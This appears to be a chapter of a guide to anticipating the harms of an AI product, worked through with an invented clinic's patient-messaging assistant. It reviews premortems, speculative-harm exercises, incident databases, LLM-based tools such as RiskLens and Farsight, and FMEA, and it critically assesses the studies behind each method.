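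In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Many people justify the premortem with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people in the experiment who treated an event as certain produced about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who thought it might happen. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good, so a team that would have listed ten reasons might list 13 without the extra three being useful. The result is often misquoted. Klein wrote that this kind of imagined hindsight made people 30 percent better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for an outcome, and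 the Alliance for Decision Education turned this into a 30 percent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

The experiment does support one detail of the method, which is that the leader should say the assistant *has* harmed a patient and avoid "might". Whether people treated the event as certain made more difference than whether they placed it in the past or the future.

Later tests are more encouraging, though Collins calls the literature thin. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, which is useful only if they had been overconfident. A 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff is closer to what a product team needs. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in fitting a new fuse to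 a torpedo. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams, and more often found risks that people on the real project had missed.

Premortems can also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises four studies that Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, but it also made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These people worked alone on their own goals, so a team may behave differently. Still, the clinic's developers could easily explain an imagined death by writing "patient ignored the emergency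 notice". To guard against this, the team can require each person to name at least one cause that was the team's own decision.

### Assuming that it succeeded

A premortem helps a team see how its plan could go wrong, but it is a poor way to find harms from a product that does well. If a booking assistant fills every appointment by nine in the morning, the project hasn't failed, so a premortem won't lead the team to think of the woman who phones at ten and can't get one.

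*Speculative Harms and Anti-Goals*, from Product on Purpose's library of exercises for product teams, describes how a team can imagine the harms a product could cause by succeeding. The team assumes that the product works and reaches many people, then writes one concrete scene in which this success hurts somebody. The team names the people harmed, including those who never chose to use the product, and considers who would abuse it, such as a stalker or a scammer. It then restates each harm as something the product must never do.

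The exercise suits products that will spread widely, collect data about people or ration something scarce, but it can distract people from ordinary harms. Some university teachers use a version based on the format of the television series *Black Mirror*. Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 of these teachers in 2022 and heard that it made harms concrete, but that students drifted into far-fetched futures. A clinic that spends its session on an assistant with a will of its own may never discuss what could go wrong on Friday evenings.

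Stories can also miss attacks. Product on Purpose cites two experiments from 2009, with 28 and 35 participants, in which Opdahl and Sindre compared written stories of misuse with attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. Participants found more threats with the trees. The clinic's team might use the story of the former partner to see why access to accounts matters, then use threat modeling to make the full list of attacks.

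### Writing as someone else, and following consequences

Sometimes a team has a good stakeholder list but can't picture the people on it. In Microsoft's game Judgment Call, each player reviews the product as one of the stakeholders. A pharmacist might give the clinic's assistant two stars because it sent the same request three times and she spent her lunch break calling the clinic. The format is familiar and makes it acceptable to complain. But players can only write complaints they already know about. The evidence for the game consists of two industry workshops, according to Product on Purpose.

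*Empathy mapping* covers a single moment in more detail. The team takes one person and notes what he says, thinks, does and feels. The man with the tight chest says he would like an appointment. He thinks it is probably nothing, and feels frightened and slightly foolish. When the assistant calmly offers him an appointment on Tuesday, he concludes that he can wait and does not call an ambulance. The team had previously seen only a delay, but now has reason to think the reply itself could make things worse. This method is best for steps where a person's state of mind affects the outcome. It is also the easiest to fill with stereotypes, since the team invents everything on the sheet.

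In a *Futures Wheel*, the team writes a change in the middle of a page, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, and adds the consequences of those in the next ring. Suppose the assistant answers within a minute, so patients write more often and monthly messages rise from 20,000 to 30,000. The receptionists' next-day check then slips to two days, and an urgent message that the assistant missed waits longer. The wheel is good for finding slow, indirect effects like this, but long chains need caution. If each of four links has a 50 percent chance of happening, the whole chain has about a 6 percent chance.

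There is little evidence about which of these methods works best, although workshops in 2026 began to test structured ones. Product on Purpose reports no controlled study showing that the success-based exercise, Judgment Call or similar games improve anticipation. If the clinic's team has time for only two methods, a premortem and its reverse are a sensible choice because together they cover both an assistant that fails and one that works.

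### From a bias to a harm

A team can also start from a known technical fault and ask whom it would hurt. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, developed a method for doing this with five kinds of bias and tried it on two imagined uses of AI: diagnosing disease and hiring staff.

The researchers had GPT-4 suggest stakeholders for each use and kept four. For diagnosis, these were the patient, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. GPT-4 then drafted short scenarios, or *vignettes*, which the researchers refined. Each vignette paired one stakeholder with an AI system that had one kind of bias. With two uses, five biases and four stakeholders per use, there were 40 vignettes.

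The judges were 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying computer science or other technical subjects, who first attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student read two vignettes and picked up to two harms per question from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, without the social-system group. ChatGPT answered the same questions for every vignette. The results went into a matrix with stakeholders as rows and biases as columns. A cell held any harm that at least half the judges had picked, or the most popular ones if none reached half. For patients in the diagnosis scenarios, the leading answers were:

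| Bias | What it means | Harm picked most often for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The training data leave out part of the population | Diminished health and well-being (60%) |
| Measurement | The system relies on a poor stand-in for what matters | Diminished health and well-being (63%) |
| Algorithmic | The model's design produces more errors for some groups | Diminished health and well-being (80%) |
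| Evaluation | The tests do not match the people who will use the system | Diminished health and well-being, and opportunity loss (56% each) |
| Deployment | People use the system in a way its designers did not intend | Diminished health and well-being (47%) |

For job applicants, the judges mostly associated the same biases with lost opportunities, which 72 percent chose under evaluation bias. For marginalised patients, they thought of stereotyping, especially when the system relied on a poor proxy (79 percent). They also identified harms to developers, such as extra work when the tests of a diagnostic system turned out to be unrepresentative.

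The percentages show what people thought of when they read a story. No patient used a diagnostic system, and nobody measured whether unrepresentative data damaged anyone's health. The 80 percent for algorithmic bias doesn't mean that such bias harms 80 percent of patients, or that it is the most dangerous of the five. Each bias also had only one storyline for each use, so judges may have been responding to the details of the story rather than to the bias.

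The statistics are also weak, with only about 16 judges for each vignette. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the answers varied with the bias for each of the eight combinations of use and stakeholder. At the conventional 5 percent threshold, the answers varied only for marginalised patients. Four more combinations passed a looser 10 percent threshold, which the researchers chose for exploration. Within these five combinations, 23 of the 205 pairings of a bias with an answer were unusually common, but about ten would appear so by chance.

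The third strongest of the 23 links, based on about two participants, was between unrepresentative data and technology-facilitated violence against the developer of a hiring tool. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some participants picked violence when the vignette contained none. They describe the links as perceptions and say that students cannot replace people who hold the roles in the vignettes.

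The blank matrix is more useful to another team than the students' answers. The clinic could put its own stakeholders in the rows and fill in the cells. Under evaluation bias, for example, the team would have to ask whether its test month contained enough urgent messages from people writing in a second language.

### When to ask the people affected

Some harms are obvious to the people who suffer them and to hardly anyone else. Shelby and colleagues collected an account from a woman who kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app to stop. Another account came from a person who was at work when a photo service displayed a picture of their dead mother. In both cases the software may have worked as its developers intended.

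When a harm depends on details of patients' lives that nobody on the clinic's team shares, the team should ask patients directly. A fluent English speaker can't reliably guess how someone will translate a phrase for chest pain into English. A language model can suggest possible translations, but the team still has to find out which ones people use.

Consulting the people affected also matters when a system would make things easier for one group but harder for another. The team can work out for itself that online booking may leave fewer appointments for people who telephone, but it shouldn't decide alone whether that is fair, because the people who telephone have the most to lose. Consulting them matters even more if the harm would be severe or permanent and they have no other clinic to go to. Other questions don't need consultation, such as whether the assistant sends the pharmacy duplicate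 requests, which an engineer should test.

After the session, Microsoft has teams seek more information from the stakeholders who might be harmed. One way is a Community Jury, which Microsoft describes as a process where affected people learn about the project from experts, deliberate together and comment on its uses and design. The clinic might invite eight patients and pay them for the evening. Some should be patients who only telephone, and the clinic has to invite them by phone because they would never see an invitation sent through the assistant. It is better to ask patients what happened the last time they needed help urgently, and exactly what they wrote or said, than to ask them to list "potential harms", which is likely to produce the same abstractions as asking engineers.

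Eight patients can't speak for everyone, and they too will struggle to foresee the effects of something they have never used. Some people can't safely take part. If a woman's partner reads her messages, an invitation to discuss that risk could put her in danger, so the clinic would do better to consult an organisation that supports victims of abuse. The team should meet the patients while it can still change permissions, because their participation achieves nothing once the design is final. Afterwards, it should tell them what it changed.

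### The clinic's list

The invented clinic's team ends its session with a wall of notes, one of which says "bias against minority patients". An engineer can't test for that, and a receptionist wouldn't recognise it if it happened. The nurse asks which patients the author had in mind, what they would be doing, what the assistant would do and what would happen to them next. The team rewrites the note:

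"A patient writing in a second language describes chest pain with a phrase translated word for word from her first language. The assistant classifies the message as routine and offers an appointment the following week. It is Friday evening, so nobody at the clinic reads the message until Monday, and her heart attack goes untreated."

Now the engineer can collect such phrases and test them, and the receptionist knows what to look for on Monday. The team can also add to the note the gap it found between second-language writers and other patients in the test month. The team keeps nine other notes in a similar form.

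| Who is harmed | What happens | Damage | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a tight chest | The assistant calmly offers him Tuesday, and he decides not to call an ambulance | Heart damage or death | Empathy map |
| A patient whose hospital doctor has replaced her blood thinner | The assistant cannot see the hospital's letter and requests the old medicine, which she takes with the new one | Internal bleeding | Intended-use sentence |
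| A woman with a violent former partner | He still has her password, asks when her next appointment is and waits outside | Fear, assault | Success exercise |
| A grandmother on strong painkillers | Her grandson requests a repeat from her account and collects it | Untreated pain for her, a possible overdose for him | Misuse sentence |
| A woman who only telephones | Online patients have taken the week's appointments, and she waits nine days with an infected leg | A stay in hospital | Success exercise |
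| A woman who has had a miscarriage | The assistant sees only the calendar and keeps asking her to confirm her pregnancy check-up | Distress | Conversation with patients |
| A girl of 16 | She requests her contraceptive pill, and the confirmation goes to an email address she shares with her parents | Loss of privacy, trouble at home | Harm taxonomy |
| The nurse | She reads 198 false alarms a month, starts to skim, overlooks a real emergency and takes the blame | Exhaustion, a damaged career | Judgment Call |
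| A receptionist | The telephone rings less, and the clinic cuts her hours | Lost income | Microsoft's question about the workforce |

The assistant misjudges a message in only two of these nine cases, those of the man with the tight chest and the nurse. In the other seven, it does what the team built it to do, so a better score on the urgent-message test would not prevent any of them.

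## Finding more harms with incident records and language models

The ten harms on the clinic's wall are the ones a few people could imagine in one session. The team can find more in public databases of harm that AI systems have already done. These reports describe real events but leave out a great deal. The team can also use a language model, which can suggest dozens of possible harms in a minute. Its suggestions can cover almost anything, so somebody has to work out which of them apply.

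### Searching by mechanism

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 incidents in it, 279 of them added since the start of 2025. A separate collection, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

Searching for "medical chatbot" is a useful start for the clinic's team, but it finds only cases from the clinic's own industry. The team also needs cases that share a *mechanism*, meaning the way the harm came about. For example, an assistant that puts an urgent message in the routine queue resembles any system that sorts requests by urgency and leaves the low-ranked ones unread, such as one that handles calls to a gas company or reports of threats on a social network.

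To find such cases, the team can rewrite each harm without naming the industry, for example as "The system ranks a request too low, and nobody looks at it in time." The team can then search for words that describe the failure, such as "missed", "delayed" or "misclassified", and read the results from other fields.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a useful match of this kind between a new product, a digital wallet for receipts, and an incident in which users of the chatbot company Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A wallet and a chatbot have little in common, but people trust both with private information. They also trust the clinic's assistant with private information, so the incident is relevant to it too.

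People often miss such connections. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked people to find harms that a detector of toxic comments could cause. Their software often showed participants a report about bias in programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Some quickly saw that the detector could have the same bias, while others passed over the report. It helps to ask the same questions about every incident. Tang and colleagues suggest asking which circumstances made the failure possible, whether the new system shares them, and what would prevent a similar outcome. If the clinic's team finds that it already has a safeguard against the failure, it still learns that it must keep that safeguard.

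Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm from a close study of more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The clinic could use these mechanisms to organise its search, running at least one search for each.

| Mechanism | What happens | What the clinic could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do something harmful | Software that secretly favours its owner's products |
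| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to a harmful end | People who use someone else's account to follow or impersonate them |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system so that it misbehaves | Messages with hidden instructions that make an assistant reveal or order something |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Systems that rank urgent requests too low, especially from people writing in a second language |
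| Failure of human oversight | A person and a system together fail to prevent a harm | Staff who stopped checking after too many false alarms |
| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has a harmful side effect | Online services that left people who telephone worse off |

Real incidents often involve several mechanisms. The missed message on a Friday evening is a failure of both the AI and human oversight, so the team should search under both headings.

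### What the records leave out

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists. As Hoffmann points out, it therefore has too many incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate, and probably too few integration harms. A newspaper is more likely to report that a chatbot insulted a customer than that a woman with an infected leg waited nine days for an appointment. This is a serious gap for the clinic, because about half of the harms on its list are integration harms.

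Many harms never reach a journalist. A patient whose message waited all weekend, for example, may not know that software sorted it. The number of incidents in a database therefore doesn't show how common a harm is, and an empty search result is not evidence that a system is safe. Even when a harm is reported, outsiders usually can't tell which model the product used, so a team may have to guess the cause from a news story.

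Incident databases miss slow harms for a different reason. They record separate events, and some harms don't happen as events. Hoffmann mentions the energy AI consumes, the damage to education when students rely on it too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. If the clinic's receptionists gradually became worse at recognising an emergency by voice, that would never be recorded as an incident, although a resulting death might be.

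Finally, incident records can only contain harms that have already happened, so they miss the most for new kinds of product. Among the products that Tang and colleagues collected, a language model classified 1.0 percent of those from May 2023 to October 2024 as autonomous agents, compared with 18.0 percent of those from the following 20 months. An assistant that sends prescription requests by itself is one of these newer products, so there are fewer years of incidents to learn from.

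The team can fill some of these gaps from other sources. The clinic's complaints file shows what went wrong when receptionists sorted the messages. Research papers describe weaknesses that have not made the news. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that mental health apps may fail to detect a crisis in adolescents or non-native speakers. The clinic already suspects that its assistant misses crises in non-native speakers, and it should now check whether the same happens with adolescents.

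### Letting software choose the incidents

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, which ranks incident reports by their relevance to a particular product so that the product team doesn't have to read all of them. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first described every product and incident by eight features: the type of technology, the class of model, the industry, the setting in which people use the system, its scale, its users, how they interact with it, and what it produces. RiskLens compares a product with an incident feature by feature, and gives the incident a score:

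score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar their written descriptions are. Each weight *β* sets how much a match counts, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, and RiskLens shows the user the five incidents with the highest scores.

A match on technology counts most, with a weight of 1.18, followed by industry at 1.06, while a match on how people interact with the system adds only 0.49. None of the eight features covers the failure mechanism. Tang and colleagues later added 13 more features, including "failure mechanism". Of the 21, setting (0.84) and industry (0.82) had the highest weights, and failure mechanism came tenth at 0.36. RiskLens therefore favours incidents from a product's own industry, which a team could most easily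 find without it.

These weights don't show that mechanism is unimportant. RiskLens learned them from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, which GPT-4o had rated for relevance from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria. One criterion was whether the industries matched, so industry was bound to get a large weight.

Tang and colleagues tested the first version of RiskLens on 50 products that were not in its training data. They compared its recommendations with those of a simpler method that ranks incidents only by the similarity of the descriptions. In blind comparisons of one incident from each method, GPT-4o rated the RiskLens incident as more relevant in 212 of 246 cases (86.2 percent). For 150 newer products, the figure was 85.3 percent.

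The problem is that GPT-4o both supplied the relevance labels and judged the comparison. RiskLens may have had an advantage over the other method because it alone was trained to predict GPT-4o's labels. The researchers partly addressed this by judging 50 of the pairs themselves, and they agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent. That makes it more likely that the recommendations are sensible, but the researchers had designed the system they were checking. With the added features, RiskLens won 91.4 percent of comparisons. However, the judging criteria had also changed and were based on the same user feedback as the new features, so the rise may not mean that the recommendations improved.

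Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people use RiskLens, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI. Each made a plan for assessing the risks of a product, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. There was no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so participants might have rated their revisions just as highly without RiskLens.

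The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. One said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling", but that the incident descriptions and sources made it possible to justify a rating. If a nurse on a team warns that patients' messages might leak, her colleagues will find it harder to dismiss this as excessive worry when she can point to a case in which it happened. Other participants noticed where an incident did not apply. One pointed out that a scenario about missing consent would not be relevant to a company that already had its users' informed consent.

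### Whether examples teach people to look

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether a tool that suggests possible harms also makes its users better at finding harms themselves. They used Farsight, which works inside the web page where a developer writes prompts for a language model. Farsight built on AHA!, a 2023 tool that uses a language model to generate examples of how a system's failures could harm different stakeholders.

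Farsight compares the developer's instructions with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and shows an alert with the number of similar reports. The number partly reflects press coverage, since a single incident can have many reports. Clicking the alert opens a panel with the headlines and with possible uses of the product, which a language model has sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses.

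The full version of Farsight can then open a tree with the developer's product at the root. It branches into the product's possible uses, then the stakeholders of each use, then the harms to each stakeholder. For a program that comments on pupils' essays, one use might be marking homework. The pupils would be one group of stakeholders, and one harm to them might be getting feedback from a program that has no information about them. A language model fills in each level when the developer clicks, and the developer can change, delete or add anything. A lighter version has the alert and the panel but no tree.

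The test involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They first worked unaided to list possible harms from a program that summarises emails. Next, they looked for harms from the toxic comment detector with one of three aids: Farsight, the lighter version, or a document that combined Microsoft's harms modeling with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, they worked unaided again, on a program that summarises articles.

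After using Farsight, people working alone listed an average of 2.42 more harms than at the start. Those who used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those who used the document listed 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective on every measure, but these figures don't support that. The tree may still have other benefits, since the people who used it were the most likely to start thinking about indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to further harms.

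More people considered high-stakes uses after using the document, but it did not help them list more harms. Wang and colleagues suspect that it exhausted three people who did worse the second time. It may also have failed to help because it asked general questions, while Farsight gave examples about the product they were assessing.

Participants listed more harms. Researchers rated the harms for likelihood and severity and found no significant change with any of the aids, but their ratings agreed only slightly. Participants also wrote the second unaided list soon after using the tool, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts. It is encouraging, though, that most participants began with ways the AI could fail at the start, and more of them began with who would use it and for what afterwards.

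Participants rated the incident panel lower than Farsight's other features. Some said the articles took time to read or had little to do with their product. For a maths tutor, the panel showed general stories about chatbots inventing facts. Farsight chose incidents whose text was similar to the developer's instructions, so it tended to find incidents about the same topic rather than ones where harm came about through the same mechanism.

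Zhao and colleagues used stories instead of lists. They took 38 ideas for consumer health products, such as an app that measures heart rate through a phone's camera, and had a language model act out scenes in which people used the products. The model then turned each scene into a story of about five sentences, some with good endings and some with bad ones.

In their experiment, 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, filled in a form about a product's uses, benefits and harms. One group only filled in the form, a second read stories first, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts before starting. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 kinds. In the group without stories, three kinds made up 79.1 percent of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy.

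The researchers measured variety with *Shannon entropy*, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more kinds of harm. If *p* is the share of answers that fall into one kind, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the kinds. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Answers divided equally among about five, eight and 13 kinds of harm would have the same entropies (each number is 2 raised to the power of the entropy). Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, harms to political and civic life, or violence that technology makes easier.

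A wider range of harms is useful when a team keeps listing the same few, but it is not always better. The three kinds that dominated without stories include a missed heart attack, a lost appointment and a leaked medical record, and a clinic could reasonably worry about these most. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the additional harms were likely or serious, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. For the clinic, stories make most sense after the team has written its own list, when they can help fill gaps. The team could, for example, ask for a scene about someone the list leaves out.

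### Teams with and without AI help

Most of these tools are designed for one person at a screen, but a harm analysis needs a team. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied groups of four to seven people in the same room. They identified what help such groups want in five workshops with 28 people, then tested the result in ten more workshops with 54 people.

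An early version of their tool posted an idea every five to seven minutes, as if it were another member of the team. Participants found it intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version helped only when someone asked. It could give a hint of a few words about a neglected area, suggest a full idea, sort the team's notes into themes or look up similar incidents. It ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is now well behind the best models.

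Six of the test workshops were about a companion chatbot that offers emotional support. One pair of teams used a Futures Wheel, one pair used empathy mapping, and one pair started from a blank page. In each pair, one team had the AI tool and the other did not. The other four workshops were about a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants, and used only the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping. People who worked in law or AI engineering then rated every benefit, risk and mitigation.

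Govers and colleagues report a clear advantage for the structured methods, but their detailed scores are more mixed, and neither method was better throughout. For the chatbot, risks averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility with empathy mapping and 3.72 with a blank page. Risks from the Futures Wheel scored 3.69 in the first ring, 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, all below the blank page. For the kidney system, first-ring risks were rated more severe than those from empathy mapping (3.95 against 3.30). The fall in plausibility across the chatbot's rings is another reason to be careful with long chains of consequences.

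The effect of the AI tool was easier to see for the chatbot than for the kidney system.

| Items the teams produced | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, no AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48 percent more items. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report a 22 percent increase, but their counts (138 items with AI and 98 without) give 41 percent. The 22 percent figure matches the increase in benefits alone, so it is probably a mistake.

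For a team looking for harms, both totals overstate the gain. The number of risks rose by only 20 percent for the chatbot and 10 percent for the kidney system. Most of the other extra items were benefits for the chatbot and mitigations for the kidney system.

The quality of the items also improved more for the chatbot. With AI, the chatbot's risks were rated more plausible, more probable and more severe, though no more novel. For the kidney system, the only clear improvements were that the risks were more specific to that system and the mitigations more effective.

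These results all come from one workshop for each combination of product, method and AI help, so a difference of 16 risks across three pairs of teams could come from a few talkative people. Hundreds of ratings don't remove this problem, because notes from the same team reflect the same conversation.

Govers and colleagues think the tool helped less with the kidney system because AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. The two kidney teams that had the tool included nobody from the health or life sciences, so they had little basis for developing or rejecting its suggestions. The model may also have lacked knowledge of transplants, in which case a newer one would do better. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, the clinic's nurse should be in the session, because somebody has to judge whether a medical suggestion makes sense.

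### Calmer teams

Before and after each workshop, participants imagined being responsible for the product and rated how they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5. After the chatbot workshops, average anxiety was 1.77 in the teams with AI and 2.47 in the teams without it. The people with AI also felt more in control and more confident about assessing risks. Their average comfort with using the chatbot themselves or recommending it to a friend or relative was 2.74, compared with 1.97 for those without AI. For the kidney system, none of these feelings differed significantly between the teams with and without AI.

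Govers and colleagues present these changes as improvements. Lower anxiety can be one, because people who dread an exercise will avoid it. Some of the Google employees who tried Farsight found it unpleasant to think about everything that could go wrong, and one said that learning about misuse they could not prevent was "adding anxiety". Unlike Farsight, the workshop tool offered mitigations, which may explain why people felt better after using it.

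The greater willingness to recommend the chatbot is harder to defend, because nobody had changed the chatbot. The teams with AI had found more risks than the others, and the raters considered those risks more severe, so if anything their members had more reason not to recommend it to relatives. They had also found more mitigations, but these existed only as notes on a board. One participant said the exercise had shown that "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", but no engineer had yet acted on them. The tool had also helped the teams find more than twice as many benefits, which could make any product more appealing.

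This looks more like false reassurance than a benefit, at least until somebody builds the mitigations. It is also dangerous in practice, because the people who attend a harm session often have a say in whether the product goes ahead. If the clinic's product manager leaves the session feeling better about the assistant, a colleague can ask which change reassured them and whether it has been built yet.

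### Relying on the model's list

In the test workshops, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Participants mostly wanted to think of their own first and turned to the tool when they were stuck or short of time. Turning to it when short of time is risky. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", and the end of a meeting is when people are most likely to accept a list that looks complete.

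Govers and colleagues also noticed that the AI's risks mostly concerned what the model could do wrong, while people's own risks were more often about long-term effects and whole systems. A clinic that started with the AI's list might get many versions of "the assistant gives bad advice" and miss the woman who can't get through by telephone. A better model may have less of this slant, but it will still lack local facts, such as that the clinic's telephone queue is longest on Monday mornings.

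Generated harms are hard to judge because the absurd ones are as well written as the important ones. Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers could use the maths tutor to explain complicated investments to their victims. Some participants found this unrealistic and others thought it relevant. One said that even a wrong suggestion helped people think beyond the obvious use. The designer who tried AI LEGO's generated personas also found it difficult to tell which harms were real.

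Long lists use up people's attention too. One Farsight user warned that people have an "empathy quota", so a tool that raises concern without suggesting any action may displace more useful work. A team that has just read 60 generated harms may have little patience left when a receptionist brings up one she has seen herself.

### A working order

The safest order is for people to write their own list first, then search the incident records, then ask a language model, and then choose what to keep. No study has compared this order with others, but it fits what participants in the workshops preferred. It also lets people write their own list before they see the model's, which they can't forget once they have read it.

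The invented clinic's team already has its list of ten harms. Two members spend an afternoon searching the incident databases by mechanism. They find the Character AI case and ask what would happen if one patient could see another's messages. They also find a case that Tang and colleagues mention, in which naviHealth, an American company, used AI to deny insurance cover for care that patients reportedly still needed. The clinic's assistant doesn't make insurance decisions, but it could refuse a repeat prescription as too early when a patient is about to travel. The team adds both harms to the list, with links to the original reports so that anyone can check what happened.

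Next, they give a language model the description of the assistant and the 12 harms, and ask which stakeholders are missing. They ask for hints before full suggestions so that they still do some of the thinking themselves. When they run out of ideas, they ask the model for specific harms, and it lists 40.

The nurse, a receptionist and an engineer go through the 40 suggestions together. They keep a suggestion only if they can say who would be harmed and what the assistant would do to cause it. Twenty-two repeat harms already on the list, three are too vague to test, and 11 assume that the assistant can read test results or other parts of the medical record, which it can't. In one of the remaining four, the assistant recognises that a message is urgent but tells a deaf patient to telephone at once.

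The team marks each harm with its source, so it can later see which method found the ones that mattered. It also keeps the 11 suggestions about the medical record in a separate list, because the product manager has already asked whether the next version could read test results.

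## Tracing how a harm would come about

The clinic's team now has a list of 16 possible harms, and to prevent them it must understand how each one would come about. For example, an urgent message could go unanswered all weekend because the assistant mistook it for a routine one. The same could happen if the assistant recognised the emergency but passed the message to a nurse who had already gone home, or if the patient's former partner logged in to her account and wrote, "I'm fine now." Buying a better model would prevent only the misreading.

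Engineers trace such paths in several ways. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part of a system could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they work out who controls what, and when that control becomes unsafe. In threat modeling, they start with someone who wants to do damage. The clinic's team tries all three on the unanswered message.

### Going part by part

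Engineers used FMEA on military equipment as early as the 1940s and later on the Apollo missions, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) recount in *From Silos to Systems*. The team begins by listing the system's parts. For each part, it writes down the ways in which the part could fail to do its job, which engineers call failure modes. It then works out what each failure would do to the patient and whether anyone would notice. Many teams also score every row and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The clinic's table might begin like this:

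| Part | How it could fail | What happens to an urgent message | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message form | Loses the connection as the patient presses "send" | It never arrives, and she waits for a reply | Nothing, unless she writes again |
| Language model | Marks the message as routine | The patient gets an appointment for next week | A receptionist's check on the next working day |
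| Urgent queue | Stops updating | It never appears on the nurse's screen | Nothing, perhaps for hours |
| Alert to the nurse | Goes to a phone that is switched off | It waits until she next looks at the queue | The nurse, when she looks |

The row on the urgent queue is the most useful. The clinic gets 200 urgent messages a month, fewer than seven a day, so an evening with none is normal. A nurse looking at an empty screen can't tell whether her patients are well or the queue has broken. An engineer thinking only about the model might never have noticed this.

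But because the team starts from failures, it tends to miss harms that occur when every part works. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 that overran the runway and caught fire. The plane's thrust reversers help it stop on the ground, and its software kept them from deploying in the air. To detect whether the plane had landed, the software checked the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels. The landing was unusual, so the software, working as its designers had intended, held the reversers back for nine seconds and stopped the pilots from overriding it.

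Something similar can happen at the clinic. At five past six on a Friday, the assistant correctly marks a message as urgent and the queue displays it, but the nurse finished work at six. The team's one-page description records that a nurse reads every urgent message but omits her working hours. No part has failed, so nobody would add a row for this to the table.

### Whether FMEA suits AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI. To draw a fault tree, engineers start with the harm and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it, often assigning a probability to each. Both methods come from hardware, where parts fail at random and manufacturers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, so the same conditions will produce the same failure until somebody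 changes the design. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also objects that engineers who use FMEA study parts one at a time and overlook what emerges when the parts interact.

The clinic's assistant misses 3 percent of the 200 urgent messages that arrive each month. Suppose the receptionists, checking the routine queue, overlook one urgent message in ten. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, 0.3 percent of urgent messages would get past both checks, or about one every two months. But if a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, the receptionist could miss it for the same reason the assistant did. If receptionists overlook half of the messages that the assistant got wrong, three a month get through, five times as many.

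Khlaaf still accepts FMEA for finding defects in components, as long as it is part of a wider analysis of the whole system. For that analysis, she recommends building on an American military standard for system safety, and first defining the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, as makers of self-driving cars do. Others have been more willing to use FMEA on AI. Rismani and colleagues list several examples, including a 2022 version for assessing fairness, although these uses don't show that the method works.

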